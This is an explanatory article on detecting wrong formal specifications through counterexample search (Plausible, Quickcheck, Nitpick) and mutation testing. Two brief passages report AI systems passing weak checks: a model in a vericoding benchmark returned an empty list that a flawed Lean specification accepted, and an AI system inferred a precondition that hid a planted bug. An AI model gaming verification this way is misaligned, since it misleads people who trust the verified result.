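# Counterexample Search and Mutation Testing for Detecting Wrong Formal Specifications

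## What it means for a formal specification to be wrong

A formal specification states in a logic what a theorem claims or what a program must do. Software can check a proof of such a statement very reliably, but only against the statement as written, and people often write statements that do not mean what they intended. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal claim behind it is a misformalization. Counterexample search and mutation testing are two families of automatic checks for such errors. Counterexample search looks for values that make the statement false. Mutation testing makes small deliberate changes, usually to a program, an output or the specification, and checks whether the verdict changes.

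### What a proof checker checks

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program in which a user states a theorem and builds a proof of it, mostly with commands (tactics) that automate the routine steps. In Lean, each tactic produces a piece of proof in the core logic, and a small program called the kernel does nothing but check these pieces. The Lean Language Reference points out that bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system.

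A program verifier checks whether code meets its specification. In the programming language Dafny, the programmer writes a contract next to each method. A `requires` clause gives the precondition, which the method may assume about its inputs, and an `ensures` clause gives the postcondition, which its outputs must satisfy. Dafny passes the resulting proof obligations to an automatic solver, Z3, and reports whether the code meets the contract on every input that satisfies the precondition. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) stress in *MutDafny* that verification shows only that code conforms to its specification, so a flawed specification can yield a verified program that misbehaves.

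Both kinds of tool take the statement as given. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means, then describes increasingly strict checks on the proof. The strictest uses comparator, a tool that rebuilds an untrusted proof in a sandbox and confirms that it proves the same statement as a trusted file. This check still assumes, among other things, that the trusted file contains no mistakes. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who claim to have proved something, points out that anyone can define a complicated proposition and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. The name doesn't affect the kernel's check, so a proof of that proposition may have nothing to do with the Riemann Hypothesis. Unless the statement is already in Lean's mathematical library, whose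 maintainers have checked its famous theorems, the guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the statement matches the claim.

### A specification for sorting

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues), which presents a framework for testing Dafny specifications, uses an example that many newcomers get wrong. A method should sort a list of integers, and its only postcondition is that each element of the output is less than or equal to the next. This condition doesn't relate the output to the input, although it sounds like a definition of sorting. Dafny therefore verifies a method that always returns the empty list, since an empty list has no two elements out of order.

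A second postcondition fixes this by requiring the output to be a permutation of the input. In Dafny, the author writes that the two have equal multisets, which are collections that ignore order but count repetitions. Comparing sets would let a method that lost duplicates pass, because [2, 1, 1] and [1, 2] have the same set of elements. If the author instead requires the output to equal the input, the specification becomes too strong, because sorting is supposed to change the order.

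For the input [1, 6, 7, 2], the three versions give these verdicts:

| Output | In order | In order, and a permutation of the input | In order, and equal to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 6, 7] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 42, 100] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 6, 7, 2] | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The contract rejects every possible output for the input in the last column, including outputs the table doesn't show. It requires the output to be both in order and equal to the input, but this input is out of order, so no program can meet the contract.

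Mistakes of this kind also turn up outside textbooks. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and had them write both the program and the proof. One Lean task was to sort a list and remove its duplicates. Its specification required the result to be in order and, for every x, required that

x ∈ result ⟺ (x ∈ input and x occurs exactly once in result).

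A model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof that it meets the specification. When the result is empty, both sides of the specification's equivalence are false for every x, the right side because x occurs zero times in the result. Unlike the beginner's version, this formula mentions the input, but it puts the condition on the count inside the equivalence when that condition should be separate. Any ordered, duplicate-free selection from the input therefore satisfies the formula, however much it leaves out.

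Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a random sample of the programs that models had verified, and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common in this sample than in the benchmark as a whole.

### The classes of error

Let a behaviour of a program be a pair (x, y) of an input and an output. Let I be the set of behaviours that a specification's author intends to allow, and S the set that the specification accepts. The specification is right when S and I are the same set, and wrong otherwise. A contract with precondition Pre and postcondition Post accepts (x, y) when Pre(x) is false or Post(x, y) is true, so it accepts any output for an input outside the precondition.

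A specification is too weak if it accepts some behaviour that the author meant to forbid, meaning that S contains something outside I. For example, it might accept the empty list as a sorted version of [1, 6, 7, 2]. Amaral and colleagues describe a Dafny method that should return the elements common to two arrays. Its postcondition uses an implication where it needs an equivalence, so it requires every returned element to be in both arrays but does not require the method to return every common element. If the lines that collect the elements are deleted, the method returns an empty list and still verifies. The omission can also be smaller. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well language models write specifications for the Rust verifier Verus, reports that a model asked to specify that two numbers share no common factor wrote only that they are not both even, which allows the pair (3,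 6).

A specification is too strong if it rejects some behaviour that the author meant to allow, so that I contains a behaviour outside S. For example, "output equals input" rejects the correct sorted output for every unsorted list.

A theorem statement can also be wrong because it is false. Its variables act as the input, and the "output" is whatever is true of them, which is fixed by mathematics. The statement is false when one of these facts falls outside S. Suppose the informal claim is that n/n = 1 for every positive integer n, and the author declares n as a natural number in Lean but forgets to require that it be positive. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the statement fails at n = 0. Because the informal claim is true, the fact that 0/0 = 0 in Lean lies inside I, and the error is a special case of being too strong. For a program, the counterpart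 is a contract that no implementation can meet.

Sometimes the error is already in the informal problem being formalized. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five collections of Lean problems, describes a problem about the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. The answer in the English version swapped two variables, giving x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ instead of u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The Lean version added another error by omitting the definition u = y − 2x, so u could be anything. The values x = 0, y = 1, u = 0, n = 0 satisfy the equation and turn the conclusion into 0 = 1. A counterexample like this shows that the formal statement is false, but not whether the error came from the English problem or the Lean translation.

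A vacuous statement is true only because its hypotheses can never all hold. S then contains every behaviour, so the statement is as weak as possible. One combinatorics problem in the audit concerned the smallest period of a sequence, and its formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period. Zero is smaller than N, and every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence met the hypotheses and the statement followed trivially from the contradiction. The same error can cost money. Goldweber and colleagues cite a verified smart contract, already in use, in which Notional Finance found a double-spending vulnerability in January 2022. Part of its specification was vacuous, and the proof had succeeded despite the vulnerability.

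Finally, a statement can be true but about something other than what was intended. In the picture, S and I then differ in both directions, and they may not overlap at all. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which describes a system for proving properties of programs in Python and other languages, reports an example. A method was supposed to return the maximum of a list, but the experimenters had planted a bug that added 1 to the result. The specification required the result to equal Python's built-in `max`. The system needed its own formal version of `max`, so it transcribed the buggy program's loop, including the extra 1. It then correctly proved that the program's result equals the result of this faulty `max`.

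Other papers call a specification unsound if it is, roughly, too strong, and incomplete if it is too weak. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) defines a contract as sound if every input that satisfies its precondition is valid and the correct output for that input satisfies the postcondition. A program that violates a sound specification therefore has a bug. A specification is complete if every buggy program violates it on at least one input.

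### Why an extra hypothesis weakens a claim

Adding a condition to a postcondition makes a specification stricter, but adding one to a hypothesis or precondition makes it weaker, which beginners tend not to expect. Suppose a theorem has the form "if H, then C". Adding a hypothesis K changes it to "if H and K, then C", which covers fewer cases and follows from the original. For programs, Goldweber and colleagues state that a specification gets weaker when someone weakens its postcondition or strengthens its precondition.

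In the sorting example, suppose the author keeps both correct postconditions and adds the precondition that the input is already sorted. A method that returns its input unchanged now satisfies the contract, even though the contract looks more demanding than before. If no input can satisfy the precondition, every method satisfies the contract, and the specification is vacuous.

Whether a strong precondition is an error depends on what the author wanted the program to handle. *Neuro-Formal Verification* describes a system that inferred preconditions from the descriptions of Python functions. In five cases it "verified" a program that contained a planted bug, and three of these came from a precondition that was too strong. One function splits a string into groups of parentheses, and the inferred precondition required a non-empty string with no leading, trailing or doubled spaces. This excluded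 exactly the inputs that exposed the bug. In another case, the function's description restricted the input to non-negative integers, and the bug appeared only for negative ones. The system was right to add a precondition there, because the altered program was correct for its stated purpose.

Leaving out a precondition makes a specification's claim stronger. *Verus-SpecGym* describes a problem about n rectangles whose statement guarantees that at least n − 1 of them share a common point. Two models omitted this guarantee from their specifications. A program that relies on it, as the problem allows, cannot satisfy either specification.

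Specialists also make mistakes about how a missing hypothesis changes a statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list missing hypotheses among the omissions that make a statement weaker than intended and easier to prove, but dropping a hypothesis can only make a statement stronger or leave its strength unchanged. Their example is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space V is finite-dimensional. They call the condition essential, but the Lean statement, which is more general than the textbook's, is still true. The proof needs only that every subspace has a complement, which follows from the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms.

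### Two questions to put to a specification

To check whether the statement fails somewhere it should hold, one can test it on generated inputs, as the tools Plausible and Quickcheck do, or search for a small finite interpretation that makes it false, as Nitpick does. One can also try to prove its negation.

A formal specification is wrong if it accepts something it should reject. To check for this, someone has to supply a wrong output or a program with a deliberate fault.

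People tend to notice when a specification is too strong, because a proof that should succeed fails. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two AI provers on 20 benchmark problems with mechanically proven defects. Neither prover solved any, since the statements were unprovable. After the statements were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A failed proof does not show where the fault lies, however, and Goldweber and colleagues note that a developer must then suspect the program and the proof as well as the specification. A specification that is too weak is even harder to notice, since the proof succeeds and people seldom look for errors after a success.

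No answer to either question can prove that the specification is correct. Such a proof would have to show that S equals I, which requires writing I down as a formula. That formula would be another specification, open to the same doubt. The definitions of soundness and completeness in *Beyond Postconditions* compare a contract with a function that gives the correct output for every input. A benchmark can supply such a function, but someone writing a new program has at best an earlier implementation, which may have bugs. Goldweber and colleagues conclude that matching a specification to its author's intent will always be a matter of best effort.

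The intention behind a specification can be hard to determine. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean statement of problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the statement a misformalization, weaker than what Erdős intended. But Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, says in Nguyễn's discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that Erdős posed the problem in two versions. According to Bloom, the Lean statement correctly renders the easier version, which appeared in two 1997 problem collections. The harder version comes from a 1996 paper, and the new proof does not appear to address it. Bloom added, as pure speculation, that Erdős may have intended the harder version in 1997 and miswritten it. If so, the Lean statement matches what Erdős wrote but not what he meant, and no search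 for counterexamples could have revealed the difference.

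## Testing a statement on generated inputs with Plausible and Quickcheck

Trying a statement on examples is the quickest way to find out whether it fails somewhere. In property-based testing, a program generates many inputs, evaluates a general statement on each, and reports any that make it false. The idea spread from QuickCheck, a Haskell library, to proof assistants: Lean has Plausible, Isabelle has Quickcheck, and Rocq (formerly Coq) has QuickChick. A test run takes seconds and often reveals that a statement is false. Bulwahn (2013), in *Counterexample Generation for Higher-Order Logic*, a thesis on Isabelle's Quickcheck, remarks that most conjectures seem to be false as first typed, usually because of a typo or a missing assumption.

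### What Plausible does with a goal

Plausible is a tactic, so a user calls it where a proof would go. It appears in older discussions as SlimCheck, its name when it was part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Its developers began moving it to its own repository in October 2024.

The documentation of Plausible works through a claim about a list of natural numbers. If the list contains some number below 3, then all its numbers are supposedly below 5:

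```lean
example (xs : List Nat) (w : ∃ x ∈ xs, x < 3) : ∀ y ∈ xs, y < 5 := by
  plausible
```

Plausible first combines the variable and the hypothesis into a single closed statement that begins "for every list xs". It then needs a `Testable` instance for this statement, which is a procedure that can test it. Lean builds this procedure from smaller ones by following the statement's structure. The "for every list xs" part requires a way to sample lists of natural numbers. The hypothesis "some x in xs is below 3" becomes "for every x in xs, if x is below 3". Both `x < 3` and `y < 5` must be decidable, meaning Lean has an algorithm that returns true or false for any particular values.

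Plausible then draws values and evaluates the hypothesis on them. If the hypothesis is false, Plausible discards the sample, doesn't count it towards the required number of tests, and draws again. An implication with a false hypothesis is true, so if discarded samples counted, a hundred lists without any number below 3 would pass as a hundred successes without testing the claim. If the hypothesis holds, Plausible evaluates the conclusion. By default, it runs 100 tests and lets the samples grow roughly steadily, up to a size setting of 100.

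A random counterexample can be large and hard to read, so Plausible shrinks it. Plausible's *Testable Class* explains that a shrinking function proposes smaller values, each with a proof that it is smaller, so the process has to stop. Plausible takes the first proposal that still falsifies the statement and repeats the procedure from there. For the list example, the documentation shows xs = [0, 5], x = 0, y = 5. Shrinking ends when none of the proposed values is a counterexample, so it can miss a smaller one. For the claim that every even natural number is below 100, the documentation shows 258, although 100 would do.

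The printed report also shows the statement's hypothesis and conclusion with the counterexample's values filled in. In an example from Plausible's README, the claim is that two arrays of equal size are equal, and the counterexample is the pair #[0] and #[1]. The line marked "guard" shows the hypothesis at these values, 1 = 1, and the line marked "issue" shows the failed conclusion, #[0] = #[1].

### A subtraction that stops at zero

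Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 7 is 0. Someone who is thinking of the integers might write this:

```lean
example (a b : Nat) : a - b + b = a := by
  plausible
```

Suppose Plausible draws a = 3 and b = 7. The left side is 3 − 7 + 7 = 0 + 7 = 7 and the right side is 3, so the statement is false. Shrinking can reduce this pair to a = 0 and b = 1, where the left side is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1 and the right side is 0. No smaller pair is a counterexample, because the equation holds whenever b is 0.

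The equation fails whenever a < b, so random tests are almost certain to expose the error. If a and b were drawn independently and uniformly from the integers 0 to 100, 5,050 of the 10,201 pairs would be counterexamples, and the chance of missing them all in 100 tests would be about 2 in 10³⁰.

There are two natural repairs. If the author meant integers, the type should change from `Nat` to `Int`. If the author really meant natural numbers, the statement needs the hypothesis b ≤ a:

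```lean
example (a b : Nat) (h : b ≤ a) : a - b + b = a := by
  plausible
```

Plausible now discards roughly half of its samples and finds no counterexample. Whenever it finds none, it closes the goal without a proof, as the command `admit` does, and Lean accepts the example with only a warning. The author still has to replace `plausible` with a proof. Here `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, can prove the statement.

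### When the hypotheses are hard to satisfy

Plausible can find a counterexample, finish its tests without finding one, or give up because it couldn't generate enough samples that satisfy the hypotheses. lean-ja's *plausible*, a page from a Japanese guide to Lean, demonstrates the third outcome with the hypothesis a ≠ a, which no number satisfies, and Plausible reports that it failed 100 times to generate suitable values. According to Plausible's documentation, giving up produces an error, but the output in the Japanese guide is a warning, and Lean accepts a file with warnings. Anyone who looks only for errors could therefore mistake a run that tested nothing for one that passed. Plausible may give up because the hypotheses contradict each other, which calls for a separate check, or because suitable values are rare.

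The message can also mislead in the other direction. Ma (2025), in *How to use `plausible`*, tested the true statement that if x and y have no common factor, then neither do x² and y. Plausible reported that it had given up "1 times", even though its trace showed several suitable pairs. Plausible's source suggests that this happened because each of the 100 rounds has a limited number of retries, and a single round that uses them all changes the overall result from "success" to "gave up". The samples start small, so the first round probably drew only x = 0 and y = 0, which no retry could make suitable because their greatest common divisor is 0. The number in the message therefore matters, since giving up in one round is very different from giving up in all 100.

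The number of invalid inputs discarded grows quickly with input size. A random list of five distinct numbers is sorted about once in 5! = 120 draws, so 100 valid tests of a statement about sorted lists take about 12,000 draws. With ten distinct numbers, they take about 363 million.

The samples left after discarding are also skewed toward short lists. Suppose a generator picks a list's length from 0 to 5 with equal probability and fills it with distinct random numbers. Lists with at most one element are always sorted, and lists of five almost never are. Of the samples that satisfy "xs is sorted", 74% have at most one element and only 0.3% have five. A run of 100 valid tests then has a 74% chance of containing no five-element list, so it would probably miss an error that appears only at that length.

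### How often a hundred tests miss

Let p be the probability that a valid sample from the generator is a counterexample. If the samples are independent, n tests find no counterexample with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of valid samples that fail | Chance that 100 tests miss | Tests needed to cut the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

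So the default of 100 tests usually catches statements that are badly wrong, such as the subtraction law, but often misses rare exceptions. A user can raise the number with `plausible (config := { numInst := 3000 })`, which often takes little extra time.

The share p depends on the generator as well as on the statement. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that returns 0 with probability ½ and otherwise calls itself and adds 1. It can produce every natural number, but n comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so a value above 30 appears about once in two billion draws. A statement that holds up to 30 and fails for every larger number is false for almost all natural numbers, but this generator would almost never produce a counterexample. The paper reports that Palamedes, a tool that builds generators automatically, produces such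 a generator. Ng and colleagues' library, Basalt, lets users prove facts about a generator's distribution, for example that a feature appears with at least a given probability.

### Random, exhaustive and narrowing search in Isabelle

A tool can also test all small inputs instead of sampling. Isabelle's Quickcheck offers both methods, and a third that works with partly unknown values. For each method, it translates the statement and the definitions it uses into an ordinary program, which can run millions of test cases in seconds.

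In random mode, Quickcheck tries a fixed number of random inputs at one size, then moves to the next size until it reaches a limit. In exhaustive mode, it tries every input up to a given size, so a search that finishes can't miss a counterexample within that bound. But the search space grows exponentially with the depth, according to Isabelle's *Examples for the 'quickcheck' command*. Bulwahn counts 125,673 lists up to size 10 and more than 1.4 billion up to size 14.

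Quickcheck saves some of this work by checking hypotheses early. For example, to test the claim that inserting x into a sorted list xs gives a sorted list, it generates xs first and chooses values for x only if xs is sorted, so one failed check rules out every value of x for that list.

Narrowing takes this further by leaving parts of the input open for as long as possible. Bulwahn illustrates it with the function `take`, where take n xs is the list of the first n elements of xs. The claim is that

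take n (take m xs) = take n xs, provided that n ≤ m and m ≤ length xs.

When n is 0, both sides are the empty list for any m and xs, so narrowing leaves m and xs as placeholders and checks all these cases with one test. Next it tries an n of at least 1 with m = 0. This violates n ≤ m, so it can discard all these cases without choosing a list.

Narrowing can also handle some statements of the form "there exists". For the false claim that some natural number n equals every natural number m, Quickcheck returns a rule for choosing an m that differs from n: a positive number if n is 0, and 0 otherwise. But it can't refute the obviously false claim that some number x equals x + 1, because it keeps splitting x into further cases and never finishes.

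Users have to request this mode. Lin told the Isabelle mailing list about trying Quickcheck on the claim that every list equal to its own reverse is some list followed by that list's reverse. Any one-element list is a counterexample, but Quickcheck returned only an error about types. Tobias Nipkow, one of Isabelle's developers, replied that the command `quickcheck[narrowing]` works. Isabelle's automatic search uses only exhaustive testing, or did when Eberl raised the matter on the same list. The developer who made that choice explained that the editor widely used in 2012 froze during a search, so there was time for only one strategy.

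Bulwahn compared the modes on 400 altered theorems from each of 13 Isabelle theories, allowing 30 seconds for each search. In most theories random and exhaustive testing did about equally well. In the theory of greatest common divisors, for instance, each refuted 203 statements and narrowing refuted 228, largely because narrowing can evaluate a wider class of statements. The exception was a theory about matchings in graphs, where random testing refuted 152 statements and the other two modes refuted 212 each. One of the false statements in that theory fails only for graphs with at least four vertices and a matching of two edges, which share no endpoint. Narrowing found a counterexample in about thirty seconds and exhaustive testing in about a minute. Random testing found none even with 100,000 tests at each size, because random values seldom form a valid matching.

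These counts don't measure the detection rate for human errors, because an altered theorem may still be true, and Bulwahn warns that some alterations produced terms no user could type.

### Generators that satisfy a hypothesis

When arbitrary inputs rarely satisfy a hypothesis, it is better to use a generator that builds only valid inputs. People can write such generators by hand, and QuickChick derives them from the definition of the hypothesis.

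Consider binary search trees, in which each node's value is greater than everything in its left subtree and less than everything in its right subtree. An author can define "t is a search tree with values between lo and hi" by two rules:

- A leaf, which holds no value, is such a tree for any lo and hi.
- A node with value x, left subtree l and right subtree r is such a tree if lo < x < hi, l is a search tree between lo and x, and r is a search tree between x and hi.

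These rules define which trees qualify, and they can also be used to build them. Given lo and hi, the derived generator picks one of the rules. For the leaf rule, it returns a leaf. For the node rule, it picks x between lo and hi, then calls itself with bounds lo and x for the left subtree and x and hi for the right. Every tree it produces satisfies the hypothesis, so none are discarded.

The order of the steps matters because if a generator built the two subtrees first, there would often be no x that fits between them. Specimen, which brings QuickChick's approach to Lean, therefore scores the possible orders for each rule before choosing one.

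QuickChick can also turn the same rules into a checker, a program that decides whether a given tree is a search tree. This helps when the author has defined a property by rules and Lean or Rocq has no algorithm for deciding it yet. In *QuickChick*, Carneiro (2024) listed derived checkers and generators among the features that SlimCheck lacked, and Specimen now supplies both. Specimen's test command takes a whole statement, builds values that satisfy the hypotheses, and reports passed tests separately from failed attempts to build such values. Its tactic leaves the goal open when a run finds no counterexample, so the goal doesn't appear proved, as it can with `plausible`.

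Derived generators need a way to stop, since a tree generator could otherwise add nodes forever. QuickChick gives each generator a number called fuel, which limits the depth of recursion. Ng and colleagues point out that a generator may then run out of fuel and return nothing, and that fuel makes it harder to reason about the distribution of generated values. Also, when a generator is derived from a hypothesis, the valid values it produces most often may not be the ones that expose errors.

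Isabelle's Quickcheck can derive generators too. Bulwahn measured how much time they save when testing the statement that removing duplicates from a sorted list leaves it sorted. Up to size 10, only 511 of the 125,673 lists are sorted, and at size 14 the proportion is about one in 174,000. Plain exhaustive testing took 404 seconds to get through size 14 and didn't finish size 15 within an hour. The derived generator covered everything up to size 20 in 0.8 seconds.

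The same method found a real flaw in a specification. Nipkow had formalized a hotel's key-card system in which the locks have no connection to the reception. Each new card carries the previous guest's key and a fresh one, and a lock that recognizes the old key switches to the fresh one. The safety claim was that once the latest guest to check in has entered an empty room, nobody else can get in. Bulwahn's derived generator produced this counterexample within a few seconds:

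1. Joe checks in and gets a card with keys k0 and k1, but doesn't use it.
2. Eve checks in to the same room and gets k1 and k2.
3. Joe checks in again and gets k2 and k3.
4. The lock still expects k0, so Joe's new card fails. He tries his old card, which opens the door and sets the lock to k1.
5. Eve's card contains k1, so she can walk in.

Random and exhaustive testing found no counterexample in ten minutes, even after Bulwahn rewrote the specification to make it easier to run, because nearly all random sequences of events are impossible in the hotel. The claim omitted the hypothesis that guests use only their most recent card. Nipkow proved the version that includes it.

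### Statements that resist testing

All these tools have to evaluate the statement, and many mathematical statements have no obvious way to do that. Plausible requires the conclusion to be decidable. For example, Lean has no general procedure for deciding "there are primes p and q with p + q = n" as written, because the search for p and q has no end. Adding bounds often solves this problem. Here p and q can't exceed n, so adding p ≤ n and q ≤ n makes the statement testable without changing its meaning.

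When no such rewriting is available, an automated theorem prover might replace the decision procedure. In *Plausible beyond Decidable?*, GasStationManager (2025) asked on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, whether Plausible could call one. Eric Wieser, a Lean developer, agreed that Plausible should eventually do this. GasStationManager's blog post *Hallucination Detection and Recovery* (2025) sketches a procedure that samples the inputs, substitutes them into the statement, and gives a prover whatever remains.

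SlimCheck can't test statements about real numbers either, for a related reason. In the Zulip thread *slim_check question* (Buzzard, 2024), Wieser called this a "pretty fatal design flaw". The tool samples values that a program can compute with. Lean can reason about the expression √2, but it can't compute the real number √2 as a value or run a test of whether two reals are equal. Wieser's remedy would be to sample expressions instead, which requires a redesign. Until then, an author can test the same formula over the rational numbers, but this misses irrational counterexamples. For example, the false claim that no real x satisfies x² = 2 would pass every such test.

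Plausible needs a way to print, sample and shrink the values of a user-defined type. The README's example is a type of pairs (x, y) with x ≤ y. Sampling x and y independently would often break this condition, so the generator samples x and a difference d and returns (x, x + d). The shrinking function likewise reduces x and d. For plain algebraic data types with no such condition, Lean can derive the generator from the definition.

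Statements about an arbitrary type α are also difficult to test, because each test has to use a particular type. In an example from the documentation, Plausible picks the integers and uses the lists [−4] and [1] to refute the claim that joining two lists in either order gives the same result. But some claims are true of the integers and false in general. One is the claim that in every commutative ring (a system with addition and multiplication that obey the usual laws), a product is zero only if one of its factors is. Tests on the integers can never refute this claim because it holds there, although it fails for the integers modulo 6, where 2 · 3 = 0.

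Isabelle's Quickcheck also used to pick the integers, but by the time of Bulwahn's thesis it preferred small finite types. A finite type lets Quickcheck evaluate "for all" and "there exists" by trying every element. On altered theorems about well-founded relations, using finite types raised the number of refutations by exhaustive testing from 47 to 233. For a theory of division, though, the integers did better, with 239 refutations against 212. In *Model finding/Automatic counter example generation in Lean* (Bayer, 2024), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said he dreamed of a SlimCheck that would refute claims about topological spaces by trying a random space with three points. Isabelle's Nitpick searches over small structures like this.

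### A counterexample to a true statement

Testing can also raise a false alarm. In January 2024 Buzzard was trying to prove that for every natural number q,

F(2q+1) · 2²�q = Σ 5ᵏ · C(2q+1, 2k+1), with k running from 0 to q,

 where the power of two on the left is 2^(2q), F(n) is the nth Fibonacci number, and C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. SlimCheck reported a counterexample at q = 1, with the message that 8 = 6 does not hold. Buzzard then put q = 1 into the statement himself, and Lean confirmed that the two sides were equal. By hand, the left side is 2 · 4 = 8 and the right side is 3 + 5 = 8.

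Wieser found the cause by switching on a trace. Before testing, SlimCheck annotates the statement with the names of its variables to make its report readable. That step had replaced one q with k. With C(2k+1, 2k+1) in the sum, each binomial coefficient is 1 and the total is 1 + 5 = 6, which matches the message. Wieser proposed a fix the same day.

Each failure that SlimCheck reported came with a proof that the tested statement was false, and Plausible also provides this proof. Henrik Böving, who had done much of the work of porting SlimCheck to Lean 4, noted that the developers had added these proofs to prevent false alarms like this one. The proof didn't help here because it was about the altered statement.

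Isabelle's Quickcheck produces doubtful counterexamples for a different reason. Some functions have no defining equation for certain inputs. For example, `hd` returns the first element of a list and has no equation for the empty list. If a test evaluates a function on such an input, Quickcheck labels the counterexample "potentially spurious". Bulwahn gives one example where the statement is true and one where it is false. The true statement is that the first element of two joined lists is the first element of the second list if the first list is empty, and otherwise the first element of the first list. This holds even when both lists are empty, because both sides are then the same unknown value, but Quickcheck still reports the empty lists as a counterexample. The false statement is that applying a function f to every element of a list and taking the first result is the same as applying f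 to the first element. Quickcheck reports the empty list as a counterexample to it.

A reported counterexample is easy to confirm, because the values are already known. In Pu (2025), in *adding heuristics to plausible*, a user wanted to check counterexamples suggested by a language model, and Böving proposed a script that fixes each variable at the suggested value. Buzzard's check at q = 1 worked the same way. To get a proof that depends on no unproved assumption, the author can state the negation of the original claim and supply the values:

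```lean
example : ¬ ∀ a b : Nat, a - b + b = a := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 0 1) (by decide)
```

The second line assumes the claim and calls it h. In the third, `h 0 1` is the claim at a = 0 and b = 1, which is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. The `decide` tactic computes that this is false. The kernel checks the proof against the statement as the author typed it, without SlimCheck's annotations. The same attempt on Buzzard's formula at q = 1 would have failed, since `decide` can't prove that 8 differs from 8.

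## Searching for finite counter-models with Nitpick

Plausible and Quickcheck evaluate a statement on particular values, so they can't test one that no program can evaluate. Nitpick, another tool in Isabelle, searches for a finite counter-model. This is an interpretation of the statement's types and symbols that has finitely many elements and makes the statement false. Nitpick can therefore handle statements about arbitrary sets, relations and functions.

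Blanchette and Nipkow introduced the tool in *Nitpick* (2010). An earlier Isabelle tool, Refute, already searched for counter-models with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula of true/false variables true. Refute handled lists, trees and other recursive data poorly. Nitpick leaves more of the work to Kodkod, a library written for the Alloy Analyzer, which checks software designs. In *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) consider Nitpick better suited than Quickcheck to problems from set theory and logic, and Quickcheck most effective for functional programs.

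### From a conjecture to a SAT problem

Suppose an author believes that every relation that is reflexive (it relates each element to itself) and symmetric (if it relates x to y, it relates y to x) must also be transitive:

```isabelle
lemma "(∀x. r x x) ∧ (∀x y. r x y ⟶ r y x)
       ⟶ (∀x y z. r x y ∧ r y z ⟶ r x z)"
  nitpick
```

Nitpick first chooses a size for each basic type. Here r relates elements of an arbitrary type, so the search can start with one element and then try larger sizes. The sizes of compound types follow from those of the basic types. If α has m elements and β has n, there are mn pairs and nᵐ functions from α to β.

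Nitpick then negates the conjecture and translates it into Kodkod's logic, where everything is a relation between elements called atoms. With three atoms a₁, a₂ and a₃, r becomes an unknown set of pairs of these atoms. The negated conjecture requires r to be reflexive and symmetric, and requires some x, y and z such that r relates x to y and y to z, but not x to z. x, y and z are also unknowns, each a set containing exactly one atom.

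A function also becomes a relation, with the condition that each argument has exactly one value. Nine of the 2⁶ = 64 relations from a two-element set to a three-element set meet this condition.

Next, Kodkod turns each unknown into true/false variables, one for each tuple that the unknown might contain. The relation r needs nine variables, v₁₁ to v₃₃, where v₁₂ is true if r relates a₁ to a₂. The unknowns x, y and z need three each, which makes 18 in total. "For all x" becomes a conjunction over the three atoms, so reflexivity becomes v₁₁ ∧ v₂₂ ∧ v₃₃. Symmetry requires v₁₂ = v₂₁, v₁₃ = v₃₁ and v₂₃ = v₃₂.

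The SAT solver finds no solution for one or two elements. On two elements, a reflexive and symmetric relation is either equality or the relation that holds between all elements, and both are transitive. Three elements are enough for a solution:

| r | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | true | true | false |
| a₂ | true | true | true |
| a₃ | false | true | true |

Finally, Nitpick translates the solution back into Isabelle's notation and prints r together with x = a₁, y = a₂ and z = a₃. The author can check by hand that a₁ and a₃ are both related to a₂ but not to each other.

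Any of the three atoms could be in the middle, so there are three such relations, which differ only in the names of the atoms. Kodkod adds constraints that exclude many such duplicates, a technique called symmetry breaking.

### How the cost grows

A set of n elements has n² ordered pairs, and a binary relation can include or exclude each one, so there are 2^(n²) binary relations on the set.

| Elements | Possible pairs | Binary relations |
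|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 512 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 25 | about 34 million |
| 6 | 36 | about 69 billion |

The number of sets of sets grows even faster. A topology is a collection of subsets. The three-point spaces that Buzzard wanted to try have eight subsets each, so there are only 2⁸ = 256 collections to consider. A six-point space has 64 subsets and about 18 quintillion collections.

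A SAT solver doesn't check these possibilities one by one, so their number doesn't translate directly into running time. Blanchette and Nipkow give the example of fitting 30 pigeons into 29 holes, with at most one per hole. There are 870 pairs of a pigeon and a hole, so the number of possible relations between pigeons and holes has 262 digits, but Kodkod establishes in less than a second that no assignment works. The example probably makes Kodkod look faster than it usually is, because all the pigeons are interchangeable and symmetry breaking helps a great deal. Such puzzles are notoriously hard for a plain SAT solver.

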